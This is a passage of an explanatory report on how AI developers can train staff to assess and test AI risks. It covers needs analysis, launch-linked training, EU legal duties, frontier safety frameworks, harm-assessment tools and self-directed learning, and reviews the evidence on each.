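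Prégent and Grinbaum used the pilots to improve the material and did not measure learning quantitatively, but their informal observations are useful for planning a course. Participants raised plenty of ethical questions but had difficulty turning them into practical measures, so the framework includes an intermediate step in which they name the requirement. A shorter version omits the choice of measures because beginners found the full exercise too much.

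Technical experts sometimes focused on one technical problem and neglected the rest. In the shop company's course, an engineer might devote a whole plan to duplicate orders and forget the shop owner who can't cancel one. People's professions also influenced where they started, with lawyers quickly turning to privacy and discrimination and many engineers beginning with robustness and safety. A trainer could therefore put someone from finance or customer support in each group.

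### Gains without a comparison group

Participants in the Meta workshops rated their own knowledge of responsible AI (RAI) before and after the training, from 1 ("What is RAI?") to 10 ("I'm an expert on RAI"). The 38 people who answered the first survey averaged 4.88. Only 16 also answered the second, and their average rose from 4.84 to 6.94. All 16 reported some improvement and said they were motivated to apply what they had learned.

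The 16 had rated themselves about the same as everyone else at the start, so they were not unusually confident. But they may have been the people who enjoyed the workshop most, since just over half of those who attended the first session came back for the second. The rise of about two points also measures only how much people felt they knew. Stoyanovich and colleagues reported no comparison group. They did not check what participants did at work in the following months, but they name this as a subject for future research.

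A newer exercise produced larger figures, but its participants were students. For *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 science and engineering undergraduates and put them in groups of three. Each group held a text discussion with three AI participants instructed to stress care for others, duty or practicality. A fourth AI system managed the turns, kept time and summarised.

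The students played the engineers of a smart contact lens that records memories, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. They followed the stages of Judgment Call, a tabletop game for product teams in industry. They listed the people the lens might affect, wrote reviews of it from those people's points of view, then identified the main problems and proposed solutions. The discussion took about an hour.

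Before and afterwards, the students rated themselves on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Seo and colleagues report the change as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary:

d = difference between two averages ÷ standard deviation

For example, if trained engineers find one more failure on average than untrained ones, and the standard deviation is two failures, d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The students' awareness of ethical issues rose by a d of 1.43 and their reasoning about consequences by 1.28, both very large effects.

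The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of this change came from the exercise. Seo and colleagues mention novelty and general learning as other possible causes. The students had also just spent an hour discussing ethics for a study that paid them about $29, so they could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for. Because the second survey came straight after the discussion, it could not show whether the change lasted.

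Seo and colleagues explain that a fair comparison was hard to design. Removing the AI participants, for instance, would also have made the groups smaller, which would have made it hard to tell what the AI participants contributed. Testing whether the whole exercise worked would have been much easier, because other students could have completed both surveys before doing the exercise.

The interviews are more informative about how to run such a session. Students said the early stages, on stakeholders and reviews, broadened their thinking most. One engineering student admitted that they usually go straight to the problem and the solution, which is similar to what Prégent and Grinbaum observed among technical experts.

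The students also complained that the AI participants agreed too readily. They rated their human peers' contributions higher, yet asked the AI participants 59 of their 74 questions, partly because it felt less awkward than challenging a person. A company using such a tool would probably want some discussion without it, since engineers also need practice questioning their colleagues.

There is reasonable evidence that a few hours of case discussion make people feel more aware of possible harm, but it is unknown whether they also write better test plans.

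### Does a needs analysis improve training?

Because there is so little direct evidence, research on other kinds of workplace training is worth considering. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) is a meta-analysis that combines 397 results from 162 sources from 1960 to 2000. It excluded studies that only compared a single group before and after training, so neither the Meta workshops nor the student exercise would have qualified.

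Training worked fairly well on average, with an effect of 0.63 on learning, usually measured with a test, and 0.62 on behaviour at work. But these averages come from largely different studies. In the 17 cases where researchers measured both, the effect was 0.66 on learning and only 0.44 on behaviour. The shop company therefore has good reason to look at real test plans as well as test scores.

The results on needs assessment are much weaker. Only 22 of the 397 results came from training for which the researchers had reported a needs assessment. Arthur and colleagues divided these 22 by whether the assessment covered the organisation's goals, the tasks in the job, the people who needed training, or some combination.

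| What the assessment covered | Effect on learning (results) | Effect on behaviour (results) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation only | 1.09 (4) | 0.35 (4) |
| Tasks only | 0.90 (4) | 0.63 (4) |
| Organisation and people | 1.93 (2) | none |
| Organisation, tasks and people | none | 0.43 (2) |

The results show no clear pattern. Task analysis was associated with better behaviour at work than organisational analysis, but with slightly less learning. The most thorough assessments did not give the best results, though with so few studies that could easily be chance. The figures also cannot show whether needs assessment helps, because Arthur and colleagues did not compare training with and without it. Studies that did not mention an assessment might still have included one.

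Research on leadership training provides better support. Lacerenza and colleagues (2017), in *Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation*, combined 335 samples of employees and estimated effects of 0.73 on learning, 0.82 on transfer to the job and 0.72 on results for the organisation and its staff. According to *Leadership Training*, a 2021 summary by the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development, programmes designed from a needs analysis led to more learning and transfer than other programmes, but not to better results.

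These numbers are not a reliable guide to what a course on test plans would achieve, because the trainees in these studies were managers and supervisors learning to lead people. Many of the samples listed by Lacerenza and colleagues also appear to have only before-and-after measurements, the same weakness as in the student exercise. Trainers who analyse needs may also take more care over the rest of the training, which would make the analysis look more useful than it is.

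The direction of the finding is still believable, because people gain little from a course on something they can already do. A company could reasonably spend a few days on the analysis before spending months of staff time on training, but the analysis does not guarantee a good course.

### How much practice helps

The leadership research also favours practice. QIC-WD's summary recommends combining information, demonstration and practice, and choosing practice if a company can use only one method. Feedback and spreading the sessions over time both improved transfer.

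Arthur and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. For thinking skills, which include writing a test plan, simulators had an effect of 0.87 on learning, compared with 0.45 for lectures and 0.20 for discussion alone, but the simulator figure covers only 192 people. Lectures also did well on behaviour at work, with an effect of 0.71 across ten results and more than 8,000 people, and there is no comparable figure for simulators. Different studies tested different methods on different people, so the methods may explain little of the difference between these figures.

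A short lecture is therefore worth keeping in the test-plan course. The argument for spending most of the time on practice comes partly from the leadership studies and partly from the task itself, since a trainer can't give feedback on a plan until someone has written it.

### When needs change faster than courses

The most serious objection to needs-led training at an AI developer is that the needs may change before the course is ready, because it takes time to find the gap and then write, test and revise the cases. The work with Meta took about a year and a half from the first designs to the final workshops. ChatGPT came out during that time, but the workshops still used cases about advert delivery and comment moderation. Those subjects still mattered to Meta, though staff starting to build chatbots would also have had other questions.

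One response is to keep courses short and easy to change. If the shop company has a separate half-day module on agents that spend money, it can replace the travel-booking case without changing the rest of its training. In the leadership research, longer programmes did not produce more learning or transfer, which is encouraging for short modules. But they did produce better results for the organisation, so a shorter course may benefit the organisation less.

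AI tools may make practice cases quicker to produce. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes tools that included simulated clients who questioned students' modelling choices and a demanding executive who made students defend a recommendation. A trainer at the shop company could set up a simulated supplier that tries to get a false invoice past the agent, and update its tactics when real fraudsters change theirs. The trainer would have to check that the simulation was hard enough to beat, given how agreeable Seo and colleagues' AI participants were.

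A company can also repeat the relevant part of the needs analysis whenever the agent gets a new power, such as signing contracts. Before anyone updates the course, two or three engineers could try to write a test plan for the new power. The next module would then cover what they missed. This works only if somebody understands the new risks well enough to mark the plans, and for a new kind of product, there may be no such person.

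The third reply is to teach methods that outlast any one product. The questions about where money can leave, who can influence the decision and what would stop a bad payment apply to an agent that buys stock, advertising or cloud computing and, with small changes, to one that can delete files. Testing people on an unseen case is a direct way to find out whether they have learned these general methods.

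But general methods can be too abstract to use. Prégent and Grinbaum start from the fact that knowing fairness matters does not teach an engineer how to design a fair system. Similarly, an engineer who asks excellent questions about payments also needs to know how the company's test accounts work, and whether a mistake there can reach a real bank. Those details change often, so a one-page guide that someone keeps up to date suits them better than a course.

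The replies answer most of the objection when a company has a few months' notice, but they help little if the stock-ordering feature launches next week. In that case the company would do better to borrow an experienced tester or set a very low spending limit, and train its own engineers before raising the limit.

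## Training tied to the procedures staff must follow

Another approach, process-led training, starts from the tasks that a launch requires. Before the shop company's stock-ordering agent goes live, staff have to work out whom it could harm, test it, and have someone ready to switch it off at any hour. The company teaches each person their part shortly before they need it.

Individual skill gaps matter less in this kind of training, at least at first. Everyone who joins the emergency roster does the same drill, including an engineer who spent ten years handling emergencies at a bank. This wastes a few hours of that engineer's time, but the company knows that everyone on the roster has done it.

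### One launch from start to finish

Suppose the launch is six weeks away. The company might divide up the work like this:

| Step | Who acts | What they must know | When they learn it | If nobody is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm assessment | Product manager and two engineers | How to find everyone a bad order could affect | A one-hour session in week 1 | A trained colleague from another team leads it |
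| Testing | Evaluation engineers | How to test an agent that spends money | A half-day module before they get test accounts | The company borrows a tester or testing waits |
| Review | An engineer from another team | How to spot what a test plan leaves out | By sitting in on two earlier reviews | The review does not count |
| Release decision | Head of product | What the results mean, and which ones stop a launch | A briefing a few days before the decision | A deputy who attended the briefing decides |
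| Monitoring | Support staff and duty engineers | What a bad order looks like, and whom to call | Week 5, before their first shift | They do not take the shift |
| Incident response | Incident commander | How to stop the agent, and whom to tell by when | A drill before joining the roster | A trained deputy takes over, or the launch waits |

The training follows the order of the work. The engineers need the harm assessment to write their test plan, so the session on harm assessment comes first. Support staff can wait until week 5, when the agent has placed some practice orders and a trainer can show them a duplicate order in the system. If they trained in week 1, they might forget most of the session by launch day.

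The head of product needs much less technical knowledge than the testers, but has to understand what the results mean. Even if the agent passes all eight tests, it may still behave badly in a situation they didn't cover. The briefing therefore uses the real results, and the evaluation engineers explain which failures they had no time to test for.

The incident commander learns mostly through drills. In one drill, a colleague announces that an AI agent has just placed an unauthorised $40,000 order, and the commander has to stop the agent, decide whom to call and start a log. A drill takes longer than reading the response plan, but it can reveal problems before a real emergency, such as an off switch that needs a second person's password.

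The last column of the table matters most when the schedule slips. If the only trained reviewer falls ill in week 5, the company can borrow another, wait, launch a smaller version for ten shops with a $50 limit per order, or let a senior manager grant a written exception. If that manager has granted four exceptions by the summer, the company has too few reviewers and should train or hire more.

### Courses that unlock a tool or a role

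A company can enforce these rules by connecting its training records to its access permissions. The test accounts that place real orders with suppliers stay locked until an engineer passes the module, and the scheduling software won't put anyone on the duty roster who has not done the drill. Managers then don't have to remind people to train, and an engineer in a hurry can't skip the course.

Locking access until staff pass a test is useful only if the test checks that they can follow the procedure. Playing a twenty-minute video to the end doesn't show that. A better test would have the engineer set a spending limit in a practice copy of the system, then show that an order above the limit fails. This takes perhaps ten minutes and checks for the mistake the company fears most.

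Skills also fade. An engineer who passes in January and first uses the test account in September may remember very little. US aviation rules address this problem by letting pilots carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The shop company could similarly let a pass lapse when the engineer hasn't used the tool for three months, or when the tool changes. This is more sensible than making everyone repeat the course each January.

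Locks create risks of their own. If they are too inconvenient, people will share passwords, and the company will no longer know who is using the account. A lock can also keep out the one person who could help in an emergency. The usual solution is an override that opens the tool at once, alerts a manager and records who used it.

### Legal duties on staff competence

The law requires much less than the shop company's arrangement. The broadest duty is in Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers companies that provide AI systems or use them in their work. The original version, which applied from February 2025, required these companies to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

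The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this with a weaker duty. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They have to consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones. The change, part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, took effect on 27 July 2026.

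If the shop company sells its agent in the EU, Article 4 therefore requires it to do something to educate the people who build and run the agent. A sensible course suited to their jobs would probably be enough. The company would not break the article merely because one engineer learned nothing, and it does not have to test anyone or lock any accounts.

Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most advanced models), protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 does not specify what qualifications a developer's staff need.

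### Voluntary codes and standards

The EU's code of practice has more detail on qualifications. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe the code as voluntary. A developer can sign it as a way of meeting its legal duties, or show compliance another way.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a team that evaluates a model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

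- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method that other people use or that has passed peer review
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

A half-day module cannot give anyone these qualifications. A developer that signs the code and has nobody who understands biological weapons will have to hire someone, bring in a partner or spend years training its own staff. The code's examples are only indicative, though, and for new fields it accepts experience from a neighbouring one. Under the code, evaluators also need enough time, and it suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. A team of experts with a week to test a model would probably fall short.

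Other parts of the code are closer to process-led training, because they create procedures that people must know before they need them. A signatory has to send regulators a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
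| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The duty engineer who takes the first call therefore has to recognise what kind of incident it might be. If that engineer files a power failure under "customer complaints" on a Friday evening, the two-day deadline could pass before anyone senior reads the note.

The code also affects who decides whether to release a model. One accepted way to divide responsibility is to have an executive monitor systemic risk without running research or product development. A company as small as the shop company could do something similar by giving someone outside the product team a veto.

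For staff in general, the code comes closest to a training requirement in its examples of a healthy risk culture, one of which is anonymous surveys showing that staff understand the company's safety framework and know how to raise a concern. A company could hardly get that result without teaching staff about the framework, but the code doesn't specify how to do so.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary but applies to a much wider range of companies. It recommends that staff and partners receive training in AI risk management so that they can carry out their duties, and that organisations define, assess and document the proficiency of the people who operate AI systems.

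ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published the same year, has a clause on competence. An organisation that wants certification must determine what competence its people need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. If it acts to fill a gap, it must also evaluate whether the action worked. This resembles the needs analysis and follow-up described earlier. The law does not require certification, but a large customer can demand it in a contract, which leaves the shop company little choice.

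### What developers' own frameworks contain

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and control the most serious risks. These frameworks would be a natural place to state which staff must know what, but the published assessments suggest that they contain little about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

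The median score for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company can hardly specify training for these roles if its framework doesn't create them.

Developers have a better example to follow in METR's (2025) template framework, which has sections on qualified evaluation teams and the resources they need. A developer that completed it would have to explain who was qualified to test its models, but could still leave out how people become qualified.

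Stelling and colleagues assessed documents and not daily practice, and the frameworks may understate what the companies do. Developers might also leave specific training commitments out of their frameworks because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A lawyer might well advise against promising that every evaluator will complete a 40-hour course.

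### Help during the task

A company can also help people while they carry out a step, instead of teaching them beforehand. Three recent studies tested this for harm assessment, and all found some improvement. However, better assessments made with help don't necessarily mean that people have learned to do them without it.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to reach practitioners who see harm assessment as irrelevant to their work. The tool uses a language model to write short, surprising stories in which the practitioner's own system hurts someone. In the paper's opening example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

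People who doubt the value of responsible AI work rarely volunteer for a study of it, so the researchers advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general and screened out people with a strong interest in the subject of responsible AI. The 29 practitioners each completed two parts of a Microsoft harm assessment for a project of their own, the first without help. For the second, some read ordinary AI-written stories about possible harms and the others read memorable ones.

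| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Memorable stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

These people also thought of more kinds of harm, which suggests their extra time wasn't only a sign of confusion. One participant, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first part and listed nothing, but after reading the stories accepted that a model could be biased against code bases that aren't in English. Both groups had stories of similar length, so having something to read cannot explain the whole difference.

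The sample was less sceptical than the paper's title suggests. Only two of the 29 participants openly dismissed responsible AI, while five already advocated it, and the type of story made little difference to those five. The tool also selects the most severe stories it generates, some of which participants found far-fetched. A team that relied on it might worry about trapped employees and overlook mundane mistakes that happen far more often.

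Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants to ask about lasting effects, and nine replied. The six who had read memorable stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. These replies are encouraging, but people who had changed nothing had less reason to reply. The participants did not repeat the assessment without the stories, so the study cannot show whether they had become better at finding harms by themselves.

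*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that helps developers with an earlier decision, choosing which model to build on. Developers usually learn about a model from its model card, a document describing what it does and where it fails. The system finds the risks listed for similar models, adds real incidents, arranges them by use and priority, and suggests remedies.

In their main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company task, such as writing subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions, then read about a real incident, read a risk report, and could change their choice. Each person did this once with RiskRAG and once with the risk sections of the original model cards, in random order. Three of the researchers scored the written explanations.

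With RiskRAG, developers and designers identified more risks and made better arguments, and developers also proposed more remedies. The media professionals' explanations improved, but by too little to rule out chance. The two models in each pair were deliberately similar in quality, so these results show how well people justified a choice, not whether they chose well.

Rao and colleagues also believe that RiskRAG made people more cautious. They base this partly on the fact that developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the reports. But confidence also fell with the ordinary model cards, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Participants' comments are better evidence of caution. One developer, for instance, planned to train the content team on sensitive information. Again, the researchers did not later test how people managed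 without the report.

The evidence for RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is weaker. The system compares a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents and shows the most relevant ones, along with possible scenarios and remedies. The study's 21 participants were all graduate students or researchers. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, then revised the diagram if they wanted to.

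Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity, feasibility and their own confidence. One said the incident reports made it easier to defend an early judgement that had been a gut feeling. But the study had no control group, and nobody independent judged the plans. People who have just spent up to two hours improving a plan will probably think it is better, whether or not the software helped.

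The diagrams came slightly closer to capturing skill than the measures in the other two studies, because they recorded a person's general approach rather than just a list of risks that the tool might have supplied. But participants revised the diagrams in the same session, and Tang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about long-term change.

A company could measure what people retain by taking the aid away at a later launch:

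share retained = (score later without the aid − score before) ÷ (score with the aid − score before)

For example, the shop company's engineers might find four serious failures before they get the aid, eight with it, and five without it three months later. They would have retained a quarter of the gain, (5 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4). For this comparison to be fair, the cases would have to be equally difficult, and even then some of the gain could come from ordinary experience.

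A low share isn't always a problem, because the company still gets the better assessment if the aid is available at every launch. A low share matters more for the incident commander, who may have no time to consult anything, and for the reviewer, who has to notice what the aid missed. It would also matter if the agent gained an ability unlike any involved in past incidents.

### When staff only learn to complete the form

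The main objection to process-led training is that people learn how to get through the procedure and little else. Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying hard to avoid this. Its governance team had written templates and training modules and coached data scientists individually.

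The data scientists still did as little as possible. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own work. Another team filled in its assessment afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Someone else, when asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none. These observations show that even patient coaching can fail, though they come from one organisation and rest on written notes because the researchers could not make recordings.

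Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had text identical to that in a small set of other cards. Some copying is reasonable because a slightly modified model shares many of the original's weaknesses, but a developer who pastes in the old text may never have considered what the modification changed.

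Compulsory security training is a useful comparison because researchers have checked what people do afterwards. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation ten simulated phishing emails, designed to get a click or a password, over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. Others received training immediately after clicking, and their failure rate was less than two percentage points below that of untrained colleagues.

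*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with an even more discouraging result. The experiment followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training pages that appeared after a click did not make people more resistant to phishing, and may have made them more vulnerable. Warnings on suspicious emails did help, which supports giving people assistance when they need it.

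Training has a better chance of helping with a product launch than with phishing. An employee decides in seconds whether an email that arrives without notice among a hundred real ones is fraudulent, whereas an engineer writing a test plan knows that it matters, has days to write it, and will have to defend it to a reviewer. The phishing results are therefore a strong argument against relying on a yearly safety course that ends with a certificate, but a weaker one against a session held just before the work.

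Process-led training also has advantages over a voluntary course. It reaches people who would never sign up, or who would drop out after one session, as many did in the Meta workshops, and they may be the ones who most need it. It trains people while they are working on a real case. It also leaves a record, so the company can check after an incident whether the person on duty had done the drill.

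That record proves only that somebody completed a step, and the phishing studies show how little this can mean. A manager who sees 100% completion may misread it and stop looking for problems.

The shop company can discourage empty answers. Its reviewer could pick one harm from each assessment and ask to see the test that covers it. If the team has written "none", the reviewer could ask whom they considered. The company could also occasionally slip a test plan with an obvious flaw into the review queue, such as one that never checks for duplicate orders. If the reviewer approves it, the company has found a gap in the reviewer's checking that the training record would not have shown.

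## Learning that staff direct themselves

Courses and launch procedures depend on somebody deciding in advance what staff should know, while in learner-led training staff decide for themselves. An engineer at the shop company might wonder how the stock-ordering agent will behave when the supplier's salesperson is also an AI agent, and spend a few afternoons finding out. No course would have covered this, because nobody else had thought of the question.

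Staff who direct their own learning can start studying a new risk the day they notice it. But they look into only what they already suspect might matter, and they may rely on bad sources or stop too early.

In *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) studied how people in the industry teach themselves about responsible AI. They interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies, including engineers, data scientists, designers and programme managers, who all had some experience of responsible AI work. They also interviewed 24 educators, who had created training or learning materials on the subject for practitioners. The participants came from 16 organisations in all, and the interviews averaged about an hour.

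Practitioners had learned about responsible AI by applying what they knew from earlier studies or jobs, by searching for material, and by learning from other people.

Participants who relied on earlier knowledge had studied subjects such as design, social psychology or medical ethics, or had dealt with data privacy in city government. Few had covered ethics in a computer science degree. A company can't supply this background quickly, but it can find out who has it. If someone in the shop company's customer support team used to investigate card fraud at a bank, the evaluation engineers should probably know. But participants found it hard to apply old knowledge to a new job, so the former investigator may need an engineer's help to turn a fraudster's trick into a test.

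### Searching for material

Most participants had learned on the job, often by searching for resources themselves. They searched their companies' internal collections for videos, guides and educational games. They also found online courses, research papers and books on algorithmic bias elsewhere, and searched social media for reports of harm caused by AI systems.

Many worried that they couldn't tell which of this material was reliable. One programme manager wanted "an authorized dealer of information" but had mostly followed people on Twitter, where the most widely shared posts may have little to do with the risks of a particular product. Searching also requires the right vocabulary. An educator pointed out that their company had used "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" at different times, so a newcomer might not know which term to search for.

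A company can solve part of this with little effort. A specialist could keep a page of about twenty recommended items, with a sentence on what each is good for and the date it was last checked. For topics the page might not cover, such as AI agents that bargain with each other, it could list a person to ask.

Even reliable material can cover a subject unevenly. Much of what participants used or taught was computational, such as how to compare a model's performance across groups of people. Lessons on adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output, focused more on how to run the tests than on who should run them or why.

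Educators chose this approach partly because it was familiar to engineers and partly because calculations are easier to mark than arguments. Several had doubts. One, who taught an exercise on removing gender bias from the numbers that represent words in a language model, feared learners would conclude that "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra". But the same educator thought people probably wouldn't care about the problem at all without such training.

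Other material was procedural, teaching people to use a particular toolkit or get through their company's review. This is useful before a launch, but someone who learns only this way will hear only about the harms that the toolkit's designers or the company's policy staff had in mind. The shop company could balance its list with a few accounts from people harmed by an automated system, such as a supplier who lost a contract because of a software error.

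### Learning from colleagues

Participants also learned through casual conversations and team chats, and some learned from people who used their products, such as doctors trying out a medical tool. One product manager first thought about the subject when the app Lensa began turning users' photos into AI portraits. Artists protested that the developers had trained the model on their work without permission, and a relative of the manager who worked in that field also spoke out.

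Anyone who learns a little can quickly become the team's teacher. One participant recalled that "everybody just started turning to me". Others had set up reading groups, newsletters and chat channels, often as side projects.

In *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) looked more closely at this kind of learning through workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. They found that people learn from each other while doing their work, for example when they reflect on a product's possible effects or figure out together how to apply a principle. They also found a significant gap between this way of learning and current training.

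Such a gap could arise because a principle like "keep humans in control" doesn't specify whether a person at the shop company must approve every stock order or only those above $500. Colleagues have to argue that out with each other, which they can't do by watching a video.

Both studies rely heavily on people who teach the subject, and they share two authors, so their agreement is weaker support than two unrelated studies would give. Interviews and workshops with educators also can't show whether people who learn from colleagues become better at the work.

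Learning from colleagues often fails, and participants mentioned a lack of time, disagreements about values, and the difficulty of teaching one's own manager. One described having "a team lead who just shuts everyone down". Madaio and colleagues add that people who learn only from mentors with similar values may just pick up the field's existing habits. A company can help by giving its specialists two hours a week to answer questions and counting this work towards promotion.

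A reading group makes these conversations more regular. If the shop company's eight evaluation engineers meet for an hour a week, the group uses one working day of staff time each week. One of them could bring an incident report to each meeting, and the group could spend the last 15 minutes writing a test for their own agent based on the incident. Without some task like this, the group may drift towards whatever its members most enjoy discussing. Inviting an expert now and then also helps, because eight people new to a subject can easily agree on something false.

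### Joining a safety team or doing a small project

Reading and talking give people little practice. To get more, a product engineer could join the evaluation engineers for three months, help test two releases, then return to the product team with a better idea of what testers look for. The company has to find someone to cover the engineer's usual job, or the engineer's manager will keep sending work. It also has to provide access to test accounts and past incident reports, and give a member of the safety team time to explain things. If either is missing, the engineer may spend the three months on routine chores.

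A mentored project is a smaller commitment, perhaps one day a week for six weeks. The engineer who is curious about AI suppliers might start with the question "How do AI agents negotiate?", which could take years to answer. A mentor could help to reduce it to something manageable, such as whether the stock-ordering agent ever exceeds its price limit when a simulated supplier invents a shortage. The engineer would then build the simulation, run it 200 times and write two pages about the results. (Fellowships offer outsiders something similar.)

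The company supplies the engineer's time, a safe test environment and half an hour of the mentor's time each week. The project will probably fail if the mentor keeps cancelling. If the mentor does all the difficult parts, the project can succeed without teaching the engineer much.

### What people wanted to learn

The participants in the 2024 interviews wanted help with topics that the available material neglected. They wanted to learn to foresee how a system could harm people in a particular setting, with case studies from their own field or country. Some also wanted to learn how to build relationships with the communities that a product affects. Existing material tended to treat these communities as a source of complaints.

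Others wanted to get better at difficult conversations. One did not feel prepared to correct colleagues' misconceptions and asked how to start a conversation about responsible AI. People also wanted to know how to raise a concern with a manager or make a business case for dealing with it. A mentor could help by playing a sceptical manager for ten minutes.

Practitioners often asked for clear instructions that they could follow immediately, while educators feared that these would encourage box-ticking. One educator thought that learners wanted something different from what they needed. This is a fair objection to letting staff choose everything, although staff with an imminent launch have good reason to want the instructions.

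The educators preferred live sessions in small groups, where people could ask questions. But their employers pushed them towards self-study, which could reach many more staff, and towards short formats such as a five-minute video. Some educators no longer had time to make training after a reorganisation, and others had been laid off.

Lack of time is also a common complaint outside AI developers. *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026) reports that employers' most common barriers to training in general AI skills were a lack of protected time, limited staff capacity and cost. Many workers taught themselves instead, through trial and error, online videos and help from peers. Some became confident and capable, but others did not, because they lacked guidance or permission to use AI. Telling staff to learn whatever they like therefore won't achieve much unless managers also take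 other work off their schedules.

### Why volunteers are a poor guide to everyone else

Madaio and colleagues recruited practitioners who already had experience of responsible AI, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people already interested in it. Of the 40 participants, 35 were in the United States. The study is good evidence of how interested people learn, but not of how many of their colleagues never try to. Those colleagues may include people who see no need to learn, like some of the data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed.

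A company has the same problem when it judges a voluntary programme by its members' results. Suppose that 20 of the shop company's 48 engineers join a reading group. Three months later, they find an average of six serious failures in a test case, while the others find three. Some of that difference may have existed before the group started. If the members could already find four failures, and the others three, the members have improved by only two.

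Even this could be too generous, because people who join a reading group probably read more in their own time anyway. A fairer test would be to draw lots among the 20 applicants, as with the test-plan course, and have half of them wait.

The lottery still doesn't measure how the group would affect the 28 engineers who did not apply. If the group helps each volunteer find two more failures but does nothing for anyone else, enrolling all 48 engineers would raise the average number found per engineer by only about 0.8 (20 × 2 ÷ 48). To measure the effect on the 28, the company would have to assign some of them at random to attend during working hours, and include in the results those who stop coming.

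This matters less when the company needs only a few experts. Two enthusiasts who learn how AI agents bargain may be enough. It matters much more for basic knowledge, such as how to report a data leak, because anyone could be the first to see one.

### When AI does much of the work

Temporary moves and small projects rely on people learning by doing. But AI can now do much of the work, and this is changing how engineers learn. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) reported that they searched documentation and forums less when they used AI, the largest change among 26 activities and experiences. They also reported talking problems through with peers less often and getting less feedback on their code.

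Some engineers think they learn faster with AI assistants. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) collected engineers' accounts at two points in time, and several engineers credited AI with helping them understand new concepts or unfamiliar code. These are self-ratings, so they may mostly reflect confidence.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning directly, in an experiment run through an Anthropic fellowship programme. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, with instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and could write the complete solution on request.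 Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

On a 27-point scale, the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the group without AI (d = 0.74). Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, which is a slightly larger gap. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 people in the other group.

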